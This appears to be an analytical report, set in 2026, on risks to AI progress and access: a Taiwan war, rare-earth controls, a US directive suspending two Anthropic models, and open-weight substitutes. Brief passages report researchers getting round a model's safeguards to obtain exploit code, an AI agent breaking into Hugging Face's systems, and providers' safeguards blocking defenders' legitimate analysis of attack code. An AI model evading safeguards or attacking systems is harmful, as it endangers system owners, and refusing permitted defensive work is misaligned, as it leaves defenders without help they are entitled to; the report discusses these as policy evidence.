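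TSMC has shown that it can transfer its engineers' tacit knowledge abroad. The City of Phoenix says the first Arizona factory's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan. But TSMC achieved this in peacetime, with its headquarters and experienced staff in Taiwan available to help. In a war, many of those staff might be unable or unwilling to leave Taiwan. The engineers already in Arizona would then have to train the workers for every new factory while keeping their own running. Samsung and Intel also have experienced staff, and both were selling 2-nanometre devices in early 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). This is good evidence of their technical skill, but not of their ability to replace TSMC's production volume.

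Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, thought it unlikely that the United States would become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Their estimate still looks reasonable. TSMC has since expanded its plans, but the third factory is due only by the end of the decade and the fifth has no date.

### From a chip shortage to a delay in AI

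Estimates of the damage vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which global chip production falls to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". The 15-year figure dates from 2022, before the Arizona plants had made any chips for sale, and it describes the whole industry rather than the small part that makes AI processors. The 20-month figure seems too low if it means replacing TSMC's volume as well as its technology, since even a finished building needs about two years of further work. A shortage of three to five years, worst at the beginning, fits the Arizona schedules better than either estimate.

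AI progress would slow over that period but not stop, because developers would keep their existing chips and keep finding better methods. The previous section's central assumptions are that methods improve 6-fold a year and computing power normally grows 4-fold. If computing power stopped growing, progress would continue at ln 6 ÷ ln 24, or 56%, of its usual pace. After four years at that pace, the frontier would be about 1.7 years behind where it would otherwise have been.

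That estimate is probably too low, since developers need chips to discover and test new methods. It also assumes that nobody attacks a data centre. Even so, a four-year chip shortage would probably delay AI by less than four years.

### The dispute over the 2043 forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 in a world otherwise on course for transformative AI, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay the technology until after 2042. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of what they called derailment.

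The 40% rests mostly on the risk of a conflict over Taiwan. In July 2021, six forecasters with strong records put the chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan that killed at least 100 people at 14% within five years. At a constant rate, that becomes 36% over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war, then raised the total because a country close to transformative AI might provoke its rivals into attacking. The original five years ended in July 2026 without such a conflict, which is little evidence for or against a forecast of 14%. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cited higher odds from prediction markets, about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though its author thought the 22% was a bit high and had bet against it.

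Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly attacked the 75% estimate. One pointed out that the forecast assumed a huge expansion of chip production before transformative AI, and that Taiwan would be far less important once all those factories were built. The authors called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have relied too much on where factories stood in 2023. They also maintained that losing TSMC would delay the technology by some years rather than block it permanently.

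Events since 2023 partly support both sides. Companies have expanded production outside Taiwan, as the critic expected. But the AI boom has also paid for more factories in Taiwan, and the island still makes about nine-tenths of the most advanced logic chips. A war in 2027 would therefore hit an industry almost as concentrated as the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described, though by 2035 a war might do much less damage than the forecast implied.

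### What a delay does to a deadline

Suppose a technology is certain to arrive in the ten years before a deadline and is equally likely to arrive at any point in that period. A four-year delay makes it miss the deadline only if it would otherwise have arrived in the last four years, so the delay cuts the chance of success from 100% to 60%. If there is a 30% chance of a war that causes this delay, the overall chance of success falls by 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points. Subtracting the full 30 points would assume that every war makes the technology impossible.

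This assumes that the war comes before the ten years begin. If it is equally likely to start at any time during that decade, the technology will sometimes have arrived already, and the loss falls to 9.6 points. The length of the delay matters more. With the same 30% chance of an early war, the loss is 5 points if the delay is 20 months and the full 30 points if it is 15 years.

The example also explains why Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose a figure as high as 75%. They expected that transformative AI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period. If the possible dates are spread evenly over only the last five years, a four-year delay pushes 80% of them past 2043. They advised anyone who expected the technology within five or ten years to reduce the derailment estimates substantially.

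An interruption in supply matters more when the deadline is near. If war broke out at the start of 2027, China would have two years to get a million copies of a model as capable as Mythos Preview running by the end of 2028. A 20-month interruption in new chips would use up most of that time.

### Could a war speed AI up?

War can also make governments spend more on AI. If leaders saw AI as decisive, they could order factories to make AI processors before phones, cancel existing contracts and pay for several packaging plants at once. In the ten-year example, a programme that cut the delay from four years to three would reduce the loss from 12 points to 9. Money would help least with the supply of EUV machines, since ASML takes 18 months to build each one.

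The forum critic made a broader version of this point, arguing that a forecast that counts shocks that delay AI should also count shocks that speed it up, such as an international race. As an illustration, he gave three such events a 5% chance each, or a 14% chance of at least one. Adding this to the paper's other numbers raised its estimate for 2043 from 0.4% to about 14%. That result depends almost entirely on the 5% figures, but even 1% for each event would have raised the estimate to about 3%. The authors agreed that it was reasonable to include such events.

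*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts that if either government came to see AI as a matter of national survival during a war, both sides might attack factories and data centres and start secret programmes. Enough sabotage could outweigh the extra wartime spending. Money that companies spend before any war may therefore be the most useful, and fear of losing Taiwan is already one reason for TSMC's factories in Arizona.

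### Who would fall further behind

China would lose chips as well, because it gets most of its AI computing power from foreign processors, and TSMC made most of those. In a war, Washington would almost certainly stop the remaining sales and pursue smugglers more aggressively. SMIC's factories might survive, but foreign parts would be harder to get. The United States would keep TSMC's Arizona factory, Intel's plants and a larger stock of existing chips than China's. It would therefore be more likely than not to keep its lead in computing power, provided it could package the chips and its own factories escaped attack.

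China might gain more from a settlement than from capturing Taiwan's chip factories. If it blockaded Taiwan without destroying the factories, the United States might relax its export controls, or even give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, in return for an end to the crisis.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick worry that this balance makes war more likely in the next few years. As American controls cut China off from Taiwanese chips, China has less to lose if the supply stops. The United States will also have less to lose as chip production in Arizona grows, so an attack meant to slow American AI would work best if it came soon. They stress that politics would weigh more in Beijing's decision than chips. China also still has a good deal to lose, because it relies on smuggled and rented processors. But if they are even partly right, a forecaster should not treat the chance of war and the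 damage from it as independent, because both could be highest before 2030.

### Rare earths and other materials

China is the supplier that everyone uses for many materials. It mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. In October it added five more, along with some processing technology and battery materials, and claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign products made with American chip technology.

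In November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year. In November 2026, one day before the suspension was due to end, the commerce ministry extended it to 10 January 2027, as AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, after another summit, China also extended a separate pause in its restrictions on selling minerals such as gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026)). That pause now runs until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

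Neither pause covered the April 2025 licence requirements, which remain in force. Buyers of dysprosium and terbium therefore still need the Chinese government's approval for each shipment, whatever happens in January.

A rare-earth embargo would threaten AI mainly through the machines that use these metals, such as the motors in chipmaking equipment and the cooling systems in data centres. A chip factory can run for some time on the equipment it already has, so an embargo would slow new factories before it stopped existing ones. It would also hurt the plants meant to replace Taiwan's. The metals are cheap and needed only in small amounts, so they are easier to stockpile than processors. As with Germany's gas, losing a fifth of the supply might cost little, but losing nearly all of it could be very expensive.

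Other countries have started to build replacements. In 2025, the Australian company Lynas began producing separated dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia. The US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. MP's large new magnet factory was not due to open until 2028. Judging by China's share of refining, these projects still have far to go, but their target is easier to reach than a chip company's because magnet makers need the same pure dysprosium every year.

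The main problem for new refineries may be commercial. If Beijing lifts its controls and prices fall, a refinery without a guaranteed price could go bankrupt before it has brought its costs down. This risk is hard to plan for because a refinery takes years to pay for itself, while Beijing extends the truce by only two months at a time.

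## Judging the loss of access to foreign AI models

Most countries have no advanced chip foundries and no AI developer near the frontier. People there use models that run on foreign servers, so a foreign government can cut off their access without stopping any hardware shipments. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and that all 50 of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. In June 2026, a US government order cut off access to two of the best models for foreign users and most Americans for nearly three weeks.

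### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations could use it, to find and fix software flaws. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

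At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including its foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Customers could still use its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

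On 26 June, a second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to certain trusted American partners and their foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still talking with the government about when foreign partners could have Mythos.

The Commerce Department often tells chip exporters by private letter that they need a licence for a particular customer, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls it unprecedented for such an order to cover every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control rented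 chips, would hardly be necessary if the department already had power over remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

### How allies and customers responded

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The European Commission said that the US export controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Hsiao (2026),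 in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, reported calls in Canada and the EU for sovereign AI, meaning models and computers under a country's own control.

The privacy association IAPP argued that the government had probably wanted to deal with a safety problem, not attack allies, and used export law because it was the only tool available. The models were as unavailable in the United States as in France, which supports this account. The motive is plausible, but a hospital that loses its model is harmed whatever the government intended.

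Companies with alternatives to sell reacted fastest. The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promoted it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three as responses to the directive, but this can be true only of the marketing, since the models must have been in development before the directive was issued.

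They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, to about 61% of use among the top models. That rise began in late 2024, and their article appeared less than three weeks after the directive, so most of the rise almost certainly had other causes, such as low prices. Many national programmes also began before the directive. Britain set up its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025, and the United Arab Emirates has been spending heavily since early 2024.

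Governments mostly hedged. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that in the last full week of June, an American official announced that 35 countries had signed a US-led declaration on AI. An Emirati minister in Washington for the event said his country wanted "strategic autonomy", and that it was too early to tell what the directive would mean. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to shift at least somewhat towards Chinese open-weight models.

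Access did not return to what it had been when the directive ended. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted that the government may approve customers for their most advanced systems. They also argue that June was not an aberration, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works.

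### Why switching takes days and building takes years

A program that uses a hosted AI model sends text to an internet address and gets text back. To change models, an engineer replaces the address, adjusts the format and checks that the old instructions still produce good results. A simple service can move in a day, but a bank that has to test and approve every change may need months. In June, many users who lost Fable could go back to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, without changing supplier. People who reached Fable through Amazon's or Google's cloud lost it too, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic.

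A country that wants its own frontier model needs processors, electricity, researchers and time for experiments. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 processors at $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, and connections of that size can take years to arrange. They cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that could match the leaders for $100 million this year would need $1.2 billion to match them in two years and $4.3 billion in three. The projection may be too steep, since Kaplan has disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fairly small training runs. But the final run is only part of the cost, and a country cannot acquire what the leaders have learned from earlier runs with money alone. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no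 country outside the United States and China is credibly on its way to an independent frontier model.

Building models that trail the most advanced ones is much cheaper than keeping up with them. A model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. Many governments spend even less by training an open-weight model a little further on their own language. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of this at under $10 million per model.

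### How good an open-weight substitute is

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. In between, the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested its hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
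|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-development test, 41 tasks | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Average step reached in a simulated network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete runs through the network, out of 10 | 1 | Not given | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was therefore the best open-weight substitute tested, but it was still well short of the models it would have to replace. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the scores compare what the models can do rather than what a paying customer would get from them. The tests also covered only hacking, and the gap may be much smaller for translation or office work. By the end of the year the comparison was out of date, because Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Mythos 5 in similar tests.

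A weaker model can sometimes be more useful if the user controls it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes an example from July, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Hugging Face finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. No government had ordered the block, but the company lost access when it needed it and already had a substitute available.

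Open-weight models are also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 for roughly half the money, while V4-Pro did worse than either.

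### Comparing the substitutes

The home-hosting cost below is Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate. The delays are rough judgements.

| Substitute | Cost | Delay | Quality | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another American company's model | Ordinary fees | Days | Close to the best | Washington |
| A Chinese company's hosted model | Usually lower fees | Days | Some months behind | Beijing |
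| An open-weight model run at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Days if the hardware is ready, otherwise months or years | Some months behind, and more as the copy ages | Imported chips and future releases |
| A pooled regional programme | Billions | Years | Unproven | Imported chips and agreement among members |
| A national frontier model | Billions, rising every year | Years, if ever | Equal to the best only if it succeeds | Imported chips |

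A country that downloads a foreign model also needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked processors for Kimi K3. If each costs $40,000, about the price of Nvidia's B300, the processors for one system cost about $2.6 million, and $50 million would pay for 19 sets. Those could serve ministries, hospitals and power companies, but not a whole economy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, keep enough hardware to run them and practise switching over, since a download site or a hosted service can close as suddenly as Fable did.

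Pooling gives small countries more computing power than they could afford separately. The EU's InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, partly for four or five data centres with about 100,000 processors each. If each processor matched an H100 and ran at 30% of its peak speed, one of these data centres could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed less than that. A completed centre would therefore have enough hardware for the final training run of a very good model, which makes the regional option look better than Woodward and Rogoyski suggest. Europe would still need researchers who know how to use the hardware, computing power for their experiments, and member governments that agree on who gets priority.

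Britain is an example of how far one rich country can get in AI on its own. British users lost access to Fable in June along with everyone else. Britain's public AI computing power grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, and a group of British companies is building a national open-weight model on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

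### Exchanging one dependence for another

In an index of national AI projects cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70% had at least one foreign partner, most often an American one. A government that builds a data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually still equips it with American chips. The United Arab Emirates has spent about $148 billion on AI and has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon, but to get American processors it had to accept US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

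The new dependence can still be safer than the old one, because chips keep working after a sales ban, while a hosted model stops at once. A country with its own data centre therefore has years to react instead of hours. Using suppliers from both the United States and China also helps, because the two governments are unlikely to cut off the same country in the same week. Clayton and colleagues found that even a small rival can remove much of a dominant country's power. This applies better to open weights than to chips, because copying weights costs almost nothing, so the rival can supply everyone.

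However, Chinese developers could stop publishing their best models, by choice or on Beijing's orders. Existing copies would keep working but fall further behind the frontier. If the frontier kept advancing at its recent pace, a copy stored today would go from about 8 points behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index to about 22 points behind within a year.

Washington might also try to restrict the fallback. After Kimi K3 came out, American officials accused Moonshot of training it on Fable's outputs, which the company denies, and suggested limiting access to Chinese models, according to Just Security. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies supported open weights in a joint statement, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Washington would struggle to stop a government that already has the weights and hardware from running a model, but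 companies that rent both from an American cloud provider might lose access.

American promises of access may not be enough to stop other countries from building their own AI models. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, which began its first services only in 2016. But a national AI model needs replacing within a year or two, while a satellite system does roughly the same job for decades.

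### Whom withholding delays

The directive was meant to keep a dangerous ability from attackers, but it also took a tool from people who defend computer systems. Commey's model compares how long each group needs to find a substitute, assuming that each has a constant chance of finding one at any moment, independently of the other. At a rate of λ (lambda) per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt).

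In Commey's main example, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, such as state hackers who can steal a model or buy access through intermediaries, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. The average waits for a substitute are about 13 and 17 months. After a year without the model, attackers have a 61% chance of having found a substitute and defenders 50%. Releasing the model would raise both chances to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, defenders therefore lose more when it is withheld.

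Open release also helps opportunists, who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall the copies, so developers should not necessarily release everything. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a head start for chosen defenders followed by open release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. In the main example, a head start of about 21 months does best, slightly ahead of immediately releasing open weights with safeguards. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%. With wider ranges for the inputs, controlled access came first in 32.3%, almost level with open weights with safeguards.

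Commey chose the inputs for illustration and nobody has measured the two rates, so these percentages are not the odds that each policy is right. The example assumes that attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although many defenders would manage with a partly adequate one.

The example is still helpful for thinking about June. At its rates, each group had less than a 5% chance of finding a substitute for a unique ability during the 18 days of the directive, so the directive would have delayed both about equally. But Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. If the claim is right, attackers already had a substitute for the ability that worried the government, and the directive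 did not delay them.

A country can also raise the rate at which its own defenders get a substitute. Suppose a government stores an adequate open-weight model and keeps hardware ready, so that its defenders wait one month on average instead of 17. If the attackers' rate stays the same, the chance that the defenders get a substitute first rises from 42% to 93%.
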